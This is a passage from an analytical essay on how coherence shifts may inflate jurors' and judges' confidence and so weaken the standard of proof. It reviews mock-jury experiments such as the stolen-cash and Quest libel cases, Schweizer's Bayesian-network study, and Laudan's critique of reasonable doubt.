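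Glöckner and Engel had expected some insensitivity of this kind. They take from the psychologist Christopher Hsee the idea that people find it hard to use a number when they have nothing to compare it with. A juror may know that eyewitnesses make mistakes and still treat a witness who is 80% sure like one who is 99% sure. In the 2008 version of their paper, Glöckner and Engel add that relying on intuition seems to make stated probabilities less influential. Participants may still have taken some account of the numbers, because the size of the coherence shifts varied with them. Glöckner and Engel propose giving jurors some context. For instance, a court might tell them how common other makes of car are in the area.

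People respond to numerical evidence in some settings. In *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt* (Baumann and Friehe, 2015), 504 participants at the University of Bonn played a game in groups of three. One player could take points from another. A third player then learned the colour of a ball drawn from an urn and decided whether to punish the first player. The ball was more likely to be black if the first player had taken the points. The third players punished in 65% of cases after a black ball and in 18% after a white one, and the quality of the evidence affected how often they punished.

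The third players had an advantage over the mock jurors, because each of them made decisions for several urns and could compare a reliable signal with an unreliable one. That fits the explanation that people need a comparison to interpret a number. But the contrast is only suggestive, because the game differed from a trial in other ways. Most obviously, a coloured ball leaves little room for building a story.

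Baumann and Friehe varied the stakes but not the standard of proof. Doubling the punishment or the harm did not change how often the third players punished. Under the formula that weighs the two kinds of error, a heavier punishment should raise the threshold, because it makes punishing an innocent person worse. The players instead applied one standard whatever the penalty, as legal doctrine requires.

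### The emotion hypothesis

None of this explains how a few sentences from a judge could affect a process that runs mostly outside awareness. Engel concedes that jury instructions are "just words". Nobody checks whether jurors follow them, and jurors face no penalty if they don't. He suggests that the instructions work through jurors' emotions.

The idea rests on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's proposal that people attach feelings, called somatic markers, to risky options, and that these feelings steer them away even when the options look attractive. On Engel's account, the reasonable-doubt instruction makes a juror feel personally responsible for a wrongful conviction. Convicting then carries an emotional warning, so she needs a stronger case to do it. He thinks the ceremony around courts and the reminder that a judge speaks in the people's name add to this feeling of responsibility.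 By contrast, the preponderance instruction relieves jurors of much of the responsibility, because it implies that society will tolerate many mistakes.

Engel's main evidence comes from the Iowa gambling task, an experiment in which players chose repeatedly between two kinds of lottery without being told which was which. One kind offered high gains but occasional ruinous losses, and the other offered lower gains and mild losses. Most players soon learned to avoid the dangerous lotteries, but people with damage to a part of the brain that brings emotion into decisions kept choosing them and quickly went bankrupt.

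The gamblers are weak evidence about jurors, because they developed their aversion by losing, whereas a juror will rarely find out that she convicted an innocent person. Engel offers the account as a conjecture, and he says that a related idea, that a fact-finder's level of confidence carries an emotional marker, "still awaits the empirical test". His own experiments can't settle the matter. The instruction changed participants' verdicts even though they had no real defendant in front of them. The wording may have been enough to arouse the feeling, or participants may simply have understood that they should require more proof.

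An experiment could help to separate these explanations by comparing the usual appeal to the juror's conviction with an instruction to convict only if guilt is at least 95% probable. If the usual appeal works through emotion, the numerical instruction should prevent fewer convictions. A difference could also arise because people find percentages hard to use, so the experimenter would need to measure participants' feelings as well. The answer matters for the reply to Simon because a feeling that makes jurors reluctant to convict would reduce convictions without correcting their view of the evidence, and it might weaken if they dislike the defendant.

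### Some effect and the intended effect

The experiments refute the claim that coherence shifts cancel the standard of proof. They are consistent with the milder claim that shifts inflate confidence by roughly the same amount under every instruction. If shifts multiply the odds by 9.3, as in the earlier example, a fact-finder who means to require a probability of 0.95 convicts once the evidence supports about 0.67. She still acquits a defendant against whom the evidence supports only 0.60, though she would find against him under the preponderance standard. An experimenter who compared the two instructions would therefore see fewer convictions under the stricter one, even though the fact-finder was wrongly convicting defendants against whom the evidence supported only 0.80.

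To detect that problem, an experimenter needs to know how many convictions the evidence warrants. Glöckner and Engel made this comparison in 2008 and found that, under both instructions, participants convicted less often than the evidence warranted. Taken at face value, this contradicts the fear that inflated confidence produces too many convictions. But the comparison is reliable only if the calculated probability of guilt is accurate, and in the stolen-cash case that probability depends heavily on the weight given to the car. If a calculation gives the car too much weight, participants have good reason to convict less often than the calculation implies they should.

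Professional judges are a different kind of check because they already know the standard and have sworn to apply the law. In *The civil standard of proof*, Schweizer (2013) gave Swiss judges and judicial clerks a dispute over an alleged loan of 20,000 francs, with no written contract or receipt. Swiss law requires the court's full conviction even in a civil suit, and the participants named a correspondingly high threshold when asked directly. At a stated conviction of only 63%, however, they were as likely to grant the claim as to reject it. A sample of the German public had a similar threshold.

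The study used one hypothetical dispute, and judges may be stricter when real money is at stake. But it still shows why a difference in verdicts between two instructions is not enough. If Schweizer had told half the judges to apply the preponderance standard instead, they might well have granted more claims, but the other half would still have decided at around 63%.

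## The view that a fact-finder's confidence should not be the standard

Larry Laudan, a philosopher of science who turned to criminal law, thinks the law should never have made proof depend on a fact-finder's confidence. Simon and his critics disagree about how much harm coherence shifts do, but both assume that a fact-finder convicts when she is confident enough. Laudan's objection to that standard would apply even if nobody re-rated any evidence.

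### Laudan's case against reasonable doubt

Laudan began with how American judges and jurists had explained reasonable doubt. The legal scholar Diego Dei Vecchi, in *Laudan’s Error. Reasonable Doubt and Acquittals of Guilty People*, lists six explanations that Laudan set out in *Is Reasonable Doubt Reasonable?* (2003) and a later book. Three are the familiar appeals to an important personal decision, a prudent person's hesitation and an abiding conviction. The others are the absence of any doubt for which one could give a reason, a high probability of guilt, and the claim that the notion is too obvious to need explanation.

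Courts have rejected all six formulations of the standard as wrong, misleading or unintelligible. Laudan's deeper complaint is that they describe a juror's state of mind without specifying what evidence would be sufficient. In medicine, a standard of proof specifies when trial results entitle researchers to conclude that a drug works, and feeling sure of it doesn't count. In criminal law, by contrast, there is proof if the jurors are sure enough, however they came to be sure. In *Truth, Error, and Criminal Law* (2006), Laudan calls the American criminal standard "a mess" and argues that due process requires courts to apply the same standard in all similar cases. A test of confidence can't guarantee that, because some jurors are credulous and others doubt everything.

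Susan Haack, another philosopher, gives the example in *The Embedded Epistemologist* (2017) of a juror who is certain of guilt because of something he learned outside the courtroom. He must still vote to acquit if the evidence at trial is too weak. Similarly, a juror who had overheard Hans on a train boasting about the stolen cash would be certain, and probably right, but she couldn't convict him on that basis. Haack concludes that degrees of proof are degrees of warrant, meaning how well the evidence supports a claim, rather than degrees of belief.

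Her example shows that confidence is not sufficient for proof. Confidence might still be necessary, since the law could require both strong evidence and a convinced juror. The Massachusetts instruction comes close to requiring both, because it calls for a moral certainty based "solely on the evidence" in the case. Coherence shifts create a harder problem than the boast on the train. The juror on the train knows where her certainty came from and can set it aside, but a juror who has re-rated the evidence sincerely believes that hers comes solely from the evidence.

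Laudan (2005), in *Por qué un estándar de prueba subjetivo y ambiguo no es un estándar*, also objects to replacing the verbal formula with a number. He argues that most jurors could not say whether their belief in guilt was 75%, 85% or 95%. Someone who buys 900 of the 1,000 tickets in a raffle can say she is 90% sure of winning. But physicists have tested general relativity for a century, far longer than the few hours a juror usually has, yet he expects most of them would shrug if asked whether its probability is above 95%.

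He also objects that the final probability depends on the juror's prior, the probability she assigned to guilt before hearing any evidence. Two jurors with different priors can weigh every item identically and still reach different verdicts. Laudan goes further, claiming, on the basis of computer modelling by Robert Causey, that virtually no evidence could take a juror from 95% sure of innocence to 90% or 95% sure of guilt. That claim is too strong. Such a juror starts with odds of guilt of 1 to 19. Three independent items as strong as the technician's identification, each with a likelihood ratio of 7, would multiply those odds by 343, raising them to about 18 to 1, a probability of guilt just under 95%.

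If fact-finders' confidence always matched the strength of the evidence, they would convict the same defendants under a test of confidence as under a test of evidence, and Laudan's objection to using confidence as the standard would be mainly of philosophical interest. Coherence shifts would make the two differ when the evidence is mixed, which is when the standard of proof matters most.

### Dei Vecchi's reply

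Laudan also believes that the reasonable doubt formula lets too many guilty people go free. Dei Vecchi replies that this appears inconsistent with Laudan's view that the formula sets no definite level of evidence, because nobody can say that an undefined level is too high.

Laudan estimated that 75% to 80% of the people acquitted at trial of violent crimes in the United States in 2008 were guilty. He relied partly on verdicts from Scotland, where juries could acquit with a verdict of "not proven". In the mid-2000s, 71% of acquitted homicide defendants there received that verdict, which Laudan took to mean that the jurors thought them probably guilty. He also used a 1960s study by Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, in which American judges called only 5% of cases clear acquittals. Applying that rate to 45,000 trials in 2008 gives 2,250 clear acquittals. Juries acquitted about 15,000 people, so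 Laudan inferred that some 85% of them were probably guilty. He settled on 75%, or about 11,200 people.

Dei Vecchi's main objection is that these figures measure how sure judges and jurors were, not how strong the evidence was. Laudan had accused the courts of confusing the two. To show that the standard acquits too many guilty people, Laudan would need to examine the evidence in the cases that ended in acquittal. His arithmetic also has a problem, because he counts everyone who is probably guilty as guilty. If the 11,200 had an average probability of guilt of 0.7, about 3,400 of them would be innocent.

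Dei Vecchi then overreaches in the other direction. He imagines a community in which confidence matches the evidence perfectly, and in which 85% of acquitted defendants had a probability of guilt between 60% and 89%. He is right that one couldn't call all those acquittals false, but he adds that, without new evidence, a critic could at most call them morally or politically undesirable. If the probabilities are accurate, at least 60% of that group should be guilty, which is 51 of every 100 people acquitted. A critic could therefore estimate the number of false acquittals quite well. The stronger objection to Laudan's estimate is that real courts don't have accurate probabilities.

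Dei Vecchi grants that Laudan's argument is sound if reasonable doubt means a degree of confidence, but he proposes to read reasonable doubt as a rule of method instead. Under this rule, the fact-finder must assess the evidence rationally and then decide whether it is good enough to convict in the case at hand. He considers the decision partly moral, because it depends on how bad a mistake would be. Others can check the assessment, since trials are public and a court may have to give reasons. *Two meanings of 'reasonableness'* argues, by contrast, that whether a doubt is reasonable is a theoretical question, so the answer can't depend on how anyone feels about the outcome. If that is right, the formula that derives a threshold from the harm done by errors may be good policy, but it doesn't define a reasonable doubt.

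Laudan had already rejected a similar hope, writing in a reply to Michele Taruffo and two other commentators that it makes no sense to require judges to justify a decision when the standard behind it has no clear meaning. Coherence shifts add a practical difficulty. A judge who convicts Hans will write that the technician was reliable and that Silvia's estimate of the driving time was rough. Her reasons will be sincere and follow logically from the evidence as she now sees it. A reviewer who reads only the judgment can't tell whether she saw the evidence that way before she began to lean towards guilt.

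### Definitions that look beyond the fact-finder's own belief

Abrams (2025), in *Reasonable doubt and reasonable priors*, keeps probabilities but abandons the threshold for conviction. One reason is a well-known puzzle about a show with 10,000 people in the audience, only one of whom bought a ticket. The probability that any particular person got in without paying is 99.99%, yet it seems wrong to convict somebody on that figure alone. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because with a large enough crowd the probability will pass any threshold short of certainty.

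On Abrams's account, the fact-finder asks whether someone who began with different but reasonable assumptions would still have enough doubt to acquit. She may think those assumptions improbable, but she can convict only if she finds any assumptions that would leave that much doubt unreasonable.

Suppose the car in the stolen-cash case has a likelihood ratio of 20. Combined with the earlier invented ratios for the technician, the loan and the school sighting, it multiplies the odds of guilt by 350. A juror who starts with eight equally likely suspects, at odds of 1 to 7, ends at 50 to 1, a probability of 0.98. Another juror thinks the code to the safe may have leaked, so she starts with 100 suspects, at odds of 1 to 99, and ends at about 3.5 to 1, a probability of 0.78. If the threshold for conviction is 0.95, the first juror convicts. Under Abrams's test, however, the first juror must consider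 whether it is reasonable to suspect a leak. If it is, and if a 22% chance of innocence leaves enough doubt, she must acquit Hans even though she is 98% sure he did it.

This would protect defendants when fair-minded people are evenly divided, as Wilkins's test of moral certainty would, because some of those who acquit probably started from reasonable assumptions.

Coherence shifts could still distort the juror's answer, because she can also re-rate whether an assumption is reasonable. As she comes to believe that Hans is guilty, a leaked code may start to seem far-fetched. In the murder case that Read, Snow and Simon used, even general beliefs about eyewitnesses moved towards the verdict. Changing the starting point also doesn't correct her ratings of the evidence. If she has inflated the odds by a factor of 9.3, as in the earlier example, even starting with 100 suspects gives odds of 33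 to 1, or a probability of 0.97, and the doubt disappears. But the test does make her reason from a position she rejects, and Simon suggested in 2004 that this kind of hypothetical thinking reduces coherence shifts.

Other scholars define the standard by comparing explanations. Ronald Allen, an American evidence scholar, would allow a conviction only if no plausible account of the evidence is consistent with innocence. The philosopher Paul Thagard, who proposes coherence networks as a guide to how courts should reason, accepts that guilt must be much more plausible than innocence, but it is hard to say how much more. These definitions seem especially vulnerable to coherence shifts, because an account consistent with innocence that seemed plausible at the start may no longer seem so at the end.

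In *Probability of Guilt*, Günther (2025) keeps the fact-finder's belief as the test but requires it to be rational. The fact-finder's confidence in guilt must stay above one half when she supposes any further possibility that she takes seriously and that is compatible with guilt. In a case he discusses, 99 of 100 prisoners kill a guard and a video doesn't show who held back. A prisoner picked at random is 99% likely to be guilty. But if the fact-finder supposes that the innocent man is either this prisoner or the one beside him, the probability falls to 50%, so she should acquit. The requirement rules out convicting on bare statistics, but it may not rule out inflated confidence. A juror who no longer takes the leaked code seriously has one fewer possibility that could lower her confidence, so her belief becomes more stable.

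### Schweizer's experiment

All these proposals need a way to find out what the evidence supports without relying on the fact-finder's overall impression. One option is to ask her about each part of the case and have a computer combine her answers. Schweizer, who ran the study of Swiss judges, tested this with students at the University of Erfurt and published the results in 2014.

He invited 120 people and paid them €6 each for a session of about an hour. A computer fault stopped six from finishing, and 16 others gave answers that contradicted the evidence. One of these said that Hans had no chance of being at the school, and that Silvia had no chance of reporting him there if he was absent. Together, those answers imply that Silvia could not have given the testimony she gave. The remaining 98 participants were just under 24 on average, and most studied education or psychology.

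Participants read the stolen-cash case, gave a verdict and estimated the probability of guilt. They then stated the probability they thought a conviction should require. After reading a definition by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, they stated the probability they thought the law required. They then answered questions about parts of the case, such as how likely the technician was to say he saw Hans leave the office if Hans had left, and if Hans had not. Finally, they estimated the probability of guilt again.

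The computer combined the answers in a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which arrows run from each fact to the facts that it directly influences, and a set of probabilities describes each influence. A small part of Schweizer's network has three facts in a chain: Hans took the money, Hans left the office at about 19:15, and the technician says he saw him leave. The participants who convicted gave these average answers:

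- Hans would have left at that time with probability 0.747 if he took the money, and 0.418 if he did not.
- The technician would say he saw Hans leave with probability 0.893 if Hans left, and 0.236 if he did not.

The technician might testify that Hans left whether or not he did, so the probability of the testimony must include both cases. If Hans is guilty, it is 0.747 × 0.893 + 0.253 × 0.236, or 0.73. If he is innocent, it is 0.418 × 0.893 + 0.582 × 0.236, or 0.51. The testimony is almost four times as likely if Hans left as if he did not, but the likelihood ratio for guilt is only about 1.4 because an innocent Hans might well have left at that time too. A juror who put the probability of guilt at 24%, the convicters' average after learning of Hans's old conviction and lost promotion, should raise it to about 31%.

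The recording of the car belongs to the same chain, since Hans had to leave the office before he could drive away. The network accounts for this, whereas multiplying the two likelihood ratios would count his departure twice. The complete network had 11 facts and needed 22 probabilities. Without the arrows, a full description of how the facts might combine would need 2,047 probabilities.

Schweizer computed each person's probability of guilt in two ways, because Hans had not called his sister-in-law to confirm that she had given him the money. One version counted her absence against him and the other ignored it. Schweizer thinks that ignoring it is legally correct, because the prosecution could have called her too. The average probabilities of guilt were as follows:

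| Participants | First overall estimate | Overall estimate after the questions | Computed, absence counted | Computed, absence ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 who convicted | 80.4% | 75.7% | 69.0% | 50.5% |
| 37 who acquitted | 45.0% | 45.1% | 62.8% | 40.5% |

The two groups' first estimates differed by 35 percentage points. The gap fell to 6 points with the sister-in-law's absence included in the computation and to 10 points without it. Answering the questions hardly changed the participants' own overall estimates, so almost all the convergence came from the computation.

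On average, participants thought a conviction should require a probability of about 94%, but they read the court's definition as requiring only 74%. Of the 61 who convicted, 46 had a first estimate that reached the 74% average. Only 20 still reached it when the computer combined their answers and ignored the missing witness. Eleven of the first estimates and 10 of the computer's reached the threshold that the participant had personally named.

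Schweizer concludes that combining separate judgements suppresses the polarisation of the evidence and reduces inflated confidence. He adds that the feeling of certainty in legal fact-finding is mostly an illusion.

### Why the two groups converged

The convergence shows that the two methods disagree, but not which is more accurate, because the case is fictional and nobody knows whether Hans took the money. The computed probability isn't a reliable benchmark either. Across all participants, it averaged 67% with the sister-in-law's absence counted and 47% with it ignored, while the first estimate also averaged 67%. Engel and colleagues put the probability of guilt in their version of the case above 99.9%.

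The drop in the number of participants who passed the threshold also depends on ignoring the missing witness's absence. When the computation counted her absence, 58 of the 98 participants reached 74%, including 19 who had acquitted, compared with 52 who had reached it with their first estimates. Computing the probability from separate answers would therefore have justified slightly more convictions than the overall impressions did, unless the court also told fact-finders to ignore her absence.

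Noisy answers could produce much of the convergence. If participants had chosen every probability at random, convicters and acquitters would have had about the same average computed probability, although nobody's judgement would have improved. The real answers were very noisy. Many participants chose 0% or 100%, and the computed probabilities had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 36 points when the absence counted, compared with 29 for the first estimates. Schweizer had predicted that the computation would make individuals agree more, but they agreed less. Because the spread was so large, the true gap could be anywhere from about −9 to 21 points, given the observed gap of 6. The gap probably shrank, but the data don't show that it disappeared.

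Both groups, however, treated the loan repayment as incriminating if Hans had not received money from his sister-in-law, and as almost irrelevant if he had. This pattern is sensible and would be unlikely if they had answered purely at random.

Alternatively, the answers may already have shifted, because participants gave their verdict before they rated the parts. Convicters thought there was a 24% chance that the technician would report seeing Hans leave if he had not left, while acquitters put it at 33%. A network that receives shifted answers will produce a shifted result. But convicters also found Silvia's testimony more reliable, which is the opposite of what a coherence shift would produce. None of the differences between the groups remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

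That similarity is hard to explain by coherence shifts. If people reach different verdicts because they have re-rated the evidence, those who convict should clearly disagree with those who acquit about the individual items. Schweizer argues that the questions reduced the shifts by making participants consider how each item could have arisen if the claim were false. But the two groups' overall estimates were still about 30 points apart after they had answered. Much of the disagreement may arise when people combine the evidence, or the questions may have been too unfamiliar to capture how participants saw it.

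The design of the network may have contributed too. Schweizer drew one diagram for everyone, so he combined all participants' answers in the same way, even if they connected the facts differently. When he tried another arrangement, the gaps were 8 and 12 points instead of 6 and 10. The similar result is reassuring, but the second arrangement was also his own and not the participants'.

A better test would use cases with a known answer, such as staged thefts. Some participants would rate each item before seeing the rest of the evidence, and others would judge the whole case. The experimenter could then compare the errors of the two methods and check whether the separate ratings still varied as widely between individuals. If they did, Laudan's original objection would apply to the computation, because one fact-finder would convict a defendant and another would acquit him on the same evidence.

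## Does confidence rise beyond what the evidence supports?

Coherence shifts weaken the standard of proof only if they leave people more confident than the evidence justifies. Several of the experiments that measured confidence used the same fictional libel case about an investor's online message.

### The Quest experiments

Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, designed the case to be as ambiguous as possible. Quest, a software company in financial trouble, sues Jack Smith, a shareholder who posted a negative message about its prospects on an electronic bulletin board for investors. Shortly after he posted it, Quest's share price collapsed and the company went bankrupt. Smith did not know that Quest had been developing a product that might have saved it.

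The two sides disagree on six points. Three are factual: whether the message was well founded, whether the message or bad management ruined the company, and whether Smith acted out of spite or to protect other investors. The other three involve law or policy: whether Smith broke a company rule about notifying the management first, whether the law should regulate speech on the Internet, and whether the Internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it doesn't.

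Fifty-four students at the University of California, Los Angeles, first rated similar points in unrelated vignettes, on a scale from −5 to +5. After a few minutes on another task, they read the case, gave a verdict, and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that it was the best possible verdict. They then rated the six points again.

Thirty of the students went through an extra stage before the verdict. The experimenters told them to wait for another judge's ruling in a related case, and meanwhile to say which side they leaned towards, how confident they were, and how they rated the arguments. The experimenters then announced that the other judge would not be ruling, so the students had to decide based on what they had already read.

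Six of the 30 participants changed sides between their leaning and their verdict, and Holyoak and Simon left them out of the main analysis. The other 48 split 26 to 22 in favour of Quest, and 75% of them rated their confidence at 4 or 5. Holyoak and Simon combined each person's ratings into a score from −5 to +5, where positive numbers favour Quest. Scores rose from 0.37 to 1.42 among those who found for Quest and fell from −0.20 to −1.56 among those who found for Smith.

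The researchers also simulated one imaginary student with a network of the kind described earlier. Before the case, every argument had a weak activation, between −0.28 and 0.18, and the only thing that favoured Smith was a slightly stronger doubt about regulating the Internet. By the end, the verdict for Smith had an activation of 0.92, where 1 is the maximum. Such a large increase from a tiny initial advantage is what confidence inflation would look like in this kind of model. But the researchers chose the links themselves, and they present the simulation only as proof that a network can produce this pattern.

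Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001), in *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, used the same case in three more experiments. They varied why participants were reading it:

- In the first experiment, 50 students knew that they would have to decide the case but were told to hold off until a prominent judge had ruled.
- In the second, 125 students thought they were taking part in a memory study.
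- In the third, 166 students read the case in order to decide it, to prepare for a fuller account from another student, or to explain it to someone else.

All of them eventually gave a verdict. The table also includes a small 1999 experiment in which a week passed between the first ratings and the case.

| Experiment | Participants analysed | Verdicts for Quest / Smith | Confidence of 3 or more out of 5 |
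|---|---|---|---|
| 1999, first | 48 | 54% / 46% | 95% |
| 1999, one-week gap | 19 | 47% / 53% | 95% |
| 2001, delayed decision | 47 | 49% / 51% | 93% |
| 2001, memory task | 120 | 56% / 44% | 88% |
| 2001, three reading tasks | 157 | 58% / 42% | 91% |

Simon and colleagues call these levels of confidence "remarkably high", which seems overstated. The midpoint of the scale is 3, and 57% chose 4 or 5 in the memory experiment and 63% did in the experiment with three reading tasks, so a large minority in each experiment was no more than moderately confident.

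The evidence that people re-rated the arguments before the verdict is stronger. In the delayed-decision experiment, the average scores of the two sides were 0.80 apart in the vignettes, 2.23 apart before the verdict and 2.55 apart after it. It made no difference whether students stated their leaning before or after they rated the arguments. Among students who were only memorising the case, the gap grew almost as much before anyone mentioned a decision, from 0.77 to 2.18. Another 25 students rated the vignettes twice without reading the case, and their ratings showed no such shift.

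### Confidence before and after the verdict

To tell whether confidence rose or was high from the start, researchers need to ask the same people twice. Holyoak and Simon did this with the students who stated a leaning before giving a verdict. The students' average confidence rose from 3.36 with the leaning to 3.91 with the verdict, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

The test covers 22 students, whose confidence rose modestly on average. If they all answered in whole numbers, only one pattern fits the published averages and test statistic: 12 students became more confident by one point, ten stayed the same and nobody became less confident.

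The students received no new evidence about Quest or Smith between the two questions. They had been expecting another judge's ruling, which might explain why they were tentative at first. Learning that no ruling was coming gave them no reason to think their leaning was more likely to be right, though a few more minutes of thought might have. They may also have interpreted the two questions differently, since a leaning sounds more provisional than a verdict. Leaving out the six students who changed sides also biases the comparison towards a rise in confidence, because the remaining students had all reached the same conclusion twice.

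The ratings of the arguments did not change significantly between the leaning and the verdict, but people's confidence kept rising. This is odd if re-rating the evidence is what makes them confident. The re-rating may have had a delayed effect, or having to decide may raise confidence in some other way.

In the delayed-decision experiment of 2001, Simon and colleagues asked for confidence at both stages but reported only the final ratings, so the experiment does not provide a second test. The direct evidence of a rise in the Quest experiments therefore comes from 22 students.

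The 1999 experiments also help to explain why a fact-finder might not notice such a change. Holyoak and Simon asked some participants to reproduce the ratings they had given before they read the case. In one experiment, after about half an hour, those who had found for Smith remembered an average score of −0.81, when their real average was −0.34. Those who had found for Quest remembered 0.16 instead of −0.10. A juror who wonders whether her view has shifted too far will compare it with her earlier view, but her memory of that view has also moved towards the verdict.

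### Confidence in other cases

Read and colleagues measured confidence in their study of whether a dating couple, Jenny and Mark, would marry. Participants decided whether to spend $50 on a necklace as an engagement present, and 37% bought it. The researchers describe the participants as quite confident, with two peaks in their confidence ratings and almost nobody in the middle. On a scale from low to high confidence, two peaks would mean that many people were very unsure. The description makes more sense if the researchers put confident buyers at one end and confident non-buyers at the other, similar to how Holyoak and Simon plotted the Quest verdicts.

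To test whether effort made a difference, they told some participants that an accurate answer would be a sign of social intelligence. This didn't change the size of the coherence shifts. In their murder case, they asked for confidence on an 11-point scale but reported only the verdicts and the ratings of the evidence.

Simon, Snow and Read varied the strength of the evidence in a criminal case. According to *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, this changed how many people convicted but not the pattern of coherence shifts. The finding is about how people rate evidence, not how confident they are, but if re-rating the evidence raises confidence, the finding suggests that people who convict on weak evidence gain about as much confidence as people who convict on strong evidence.

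A more recent experiment, one of several in *The Coherence Effect*, replicated the re-rating on a larger scale. Simon and colleagues analysed the answers of 538 people who judged Jason Wells, an employee accused of murdering a security guard while stealing $5,200 from a safe. The eyewitness was "absolutely certain" of his identification in one version and "not certain at all" in the other. The conviction rate was 35% with the uncertain witness and 61% with the certain one, and the average estimate of the likelihood that Wells was guilty rose from 53 to 67 out of 100. As in the earlier studies, those who convicted and those who acquitted had re-rated the facts in opposite directions. But the researchers asked how likely guilt was, not how sure people were of their verdict, so the experiment could not replicate the rise in confidence.

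### What an even split can show

The calculation that exposed overconfidence in a group evenly divided about Hans also works for uneven splits. Suppose that a share *f* of a group answers yes to a factual question and the rest answer no. If the true answer is yes, the share who are right is *f*. If it is no, the share who are right is 1 − *f*. Now let *c* be the average probability that people give to their own answer being correct. Their average confidence must exceed their accuracy by at least

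*c* − max(*f*, 1 − *f*).

In a group that splits 49 to 51, at most 51% can be right, so an average confidence of 85% would be too high by at least 34 percentage points. In a group that splits 37 to 63, the same average would be too high by 22 points if the majority is right and by 48 points if the minority is.

The calculation is attractive because it doesn't depend on any theory about how people reason. But it requires a factual question and answers given as probabilities, and the Quest experiments had neither.

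The researchers labelled their five-point confidence scale only as running from low to high, so the ratings can't be read directly as probabilities. If 1 meant a pure guess, 5 meant certainty and the points between were evenly spaced, an average of 3.91 would correspond to about 86%. In a group that split 54 to 46, at most 54% could be right, so that average would be at least 32 points too high. But a student might equally use 3 or 4 to mean "somewhat more likely than not", and then she might not be overconfident.

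The students were also rating whether they had reached the best possible verdict, which is different from whether a claim is true. Someone offered an even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning can be almost certain that accepting is the right decision. Similarly, a juror who finds Quest's case only slightly stronger could be sure that Quest should win under the preponderance standard.

In a criminal case the difference is greater, because a juror who acquits doesn't have to believe the defendant is innocent. Schweizer's acquitters at first put the probability of Hans's guilt at 45% on average. They could have been very confident in acquitting him while having little idea whether he took the money. An even split between convictions and acquittals therefore doesn't mean half the jurors are wrong about the facts. Researchers would have to ask everyone whether the defendant did it and how sure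 they are of that answer.

The Quest verdict raises a further difficulty because it depends partly on policy. Before hearing of the case, students who would later find for Quest tended to agree that the law should regulate communications on the Internet (average rating 1.96), while those who would find for Smith tended to disagree (−1.09). This was the only one of the ten vignette questions on which the two groups differed significantly. If two students reach opposite verdicts because they value free speech differently, there may be no fact that makes one of them wrong. Even if other legal questions have correct answers, this one may not, because Holyoak and Simon deliberately set the case in what they call "a gray area of the law".

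The Jason Wells case suits the calculation better, because he either killed the guard or didn't, and participants estimated the likelihood that he did from 0 to 100. Their estimates had standard deviations of about 29 points with the uncertain witness and 31 with the certain one. Estimates typically differ from any fixed value by at least their standard deviation, so participants typically missed the probability the evidence supported, whatever it was, by at least about 30 points.

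That is a large error, but not necessarily inflation. Someone who said 85% was too confident in guilt if the evidence supported a probability of 55%, but too cautious if it supported 95%. Some of the spread could also be reasonable, as Abrams would point out, because people may begin with different but defensible assumptions about who else could have done it. People read the same evidence very differently, but researchers can't show that they are too confident without a benchmark for what the evidence supports.

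We also can't learn much about a person's confidence in general from one divided case. Suppose a judge hears 100 cases and is always 90% sure of her answer. Eighty of the cases are clear, and she gets them all right. The other 20 divide people evenly, and she gets half of them right. She is right in 90 of the 100 cases, so her calibration, the match between her stated confidence and how often she is right, is perfect overall. But she is 10 points underconfident in the clear cases and 40 points overconfident in the divided ones. She lacks discrimination, because her confidence doesn't distinguish the clear cases from the divided ones.

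An experimenter who tested this judge only on cases like Quest would conclude that she was badly overconfident, but someone who looked at her whole record would find no overconfidence. The divided cases matter more for the standard of proof, because if the law requires her to be 90% sure, she will act on her belief in all 20 of them and be wrong in ten.

### Whether re-rating causes the confidence

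Several findings link distorting the evidence or using it selectively to greater confidence. In a mock civil trial, the decision researchers Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo found that confidence increased with distortion. *How Well Do Jurors Reason?* reports that people who built a single story from selected evidence were very certain of their verdicts, which were more extreme than those of people who tested several stories against all the evidence.

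These are correlations, so re-rating the evidence may not be what makes people confident. They may become confident early and then interpret the remaining evidence to fit, as the Cultural Cognition Project's simulation assumes. Or some people may dislike ambiguity, which would make them both neglect conflicting evidence and choose high numbers on a confidence scale.

Experiments have established part of the causal chain. In their third experiment, Holyoak and Simon gave 64 students one of two versions of the Quest case, in which Smith had a history of either constructively criticising the companies he invested in or harming and libelling them. Quest won 28% of the verdicts against the constructive Smith and 78% against the disreputable one. Students who read about the disreputable Smith also became more likely to believe that his message was unfounded and that it had caused the collapse.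 Their views on free speech and on the newspaper analogy moved in the same direction, but not by enough to rule out chance.

Some of this could be sensible, since a man with a record of libel is less believable when he says that his message was true. The researchers tested this explanation by fitting statistical models to the results. The model in which Smith's history directly affected only his apparent motive, and reached the other arguments through the verdict, fitted better than models in which it directly affected several arguments. But these models can't separate belief in the verdict from confidence, because the researchers had combined the two into one score, from −5 (a fully confident verdict for Smith) to 5 (a fully confident verdict for Quest).

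The Jason Wells experiment supports the same conclusion. When the eyewitness was certain, participants agreed less with the facts that suggested innocence, such as whether Wells could have driven across town in time to collect his child. Their average agreement fell from 1.05 to 0.19 on a scale from −5 to +5, although the eyewitness's certainty is not evidence about the traffic.

In both experiments, the researchers changed one piece of information, which changed what people believed about the case, and their view of other evidence shifted to match. This is good evidence that an emerging conclusion causes people to re-rate the evidence. The argument about the standard of proof also depends on the re-rated evidence strengthening the conclusion. The network model predicts this, but neither experiment tested it separately, and the 22 students whose confidence rose while their ratings barely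 changed are a reason not to assume it.

The memory experiment shows that people re-rate evidence even when they have no decision to defend. But a student memorising a lawsuit can still form an early impression of who deserves to win, so the experiment doesn't settle the question either.

If re-rating produces the excess confidence, having jurors record the weight of each item as they hear it might help correct it. If the confidence comes first, jurors might keep their recorded weights and remain just as sure. Schweizer's detailed questions hardly changed participants' overall estimates, which fits the second possibility, although the participants had already given a verdict.

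An experiment could separate the effects of early confidence and of re-rating the evidence by varying them independently. Everyone would hear the same evidence about one factual question. Half would hear the strongest items for one side first, which should make them confident early, and half would hear items from the two sides alternately. Within each half, everyone would write down a rating of each item. Some would have to keep their first ratings and refer to them when they decided, while others could revise theirs. After each item, everyone would state the probability that the claim was true.

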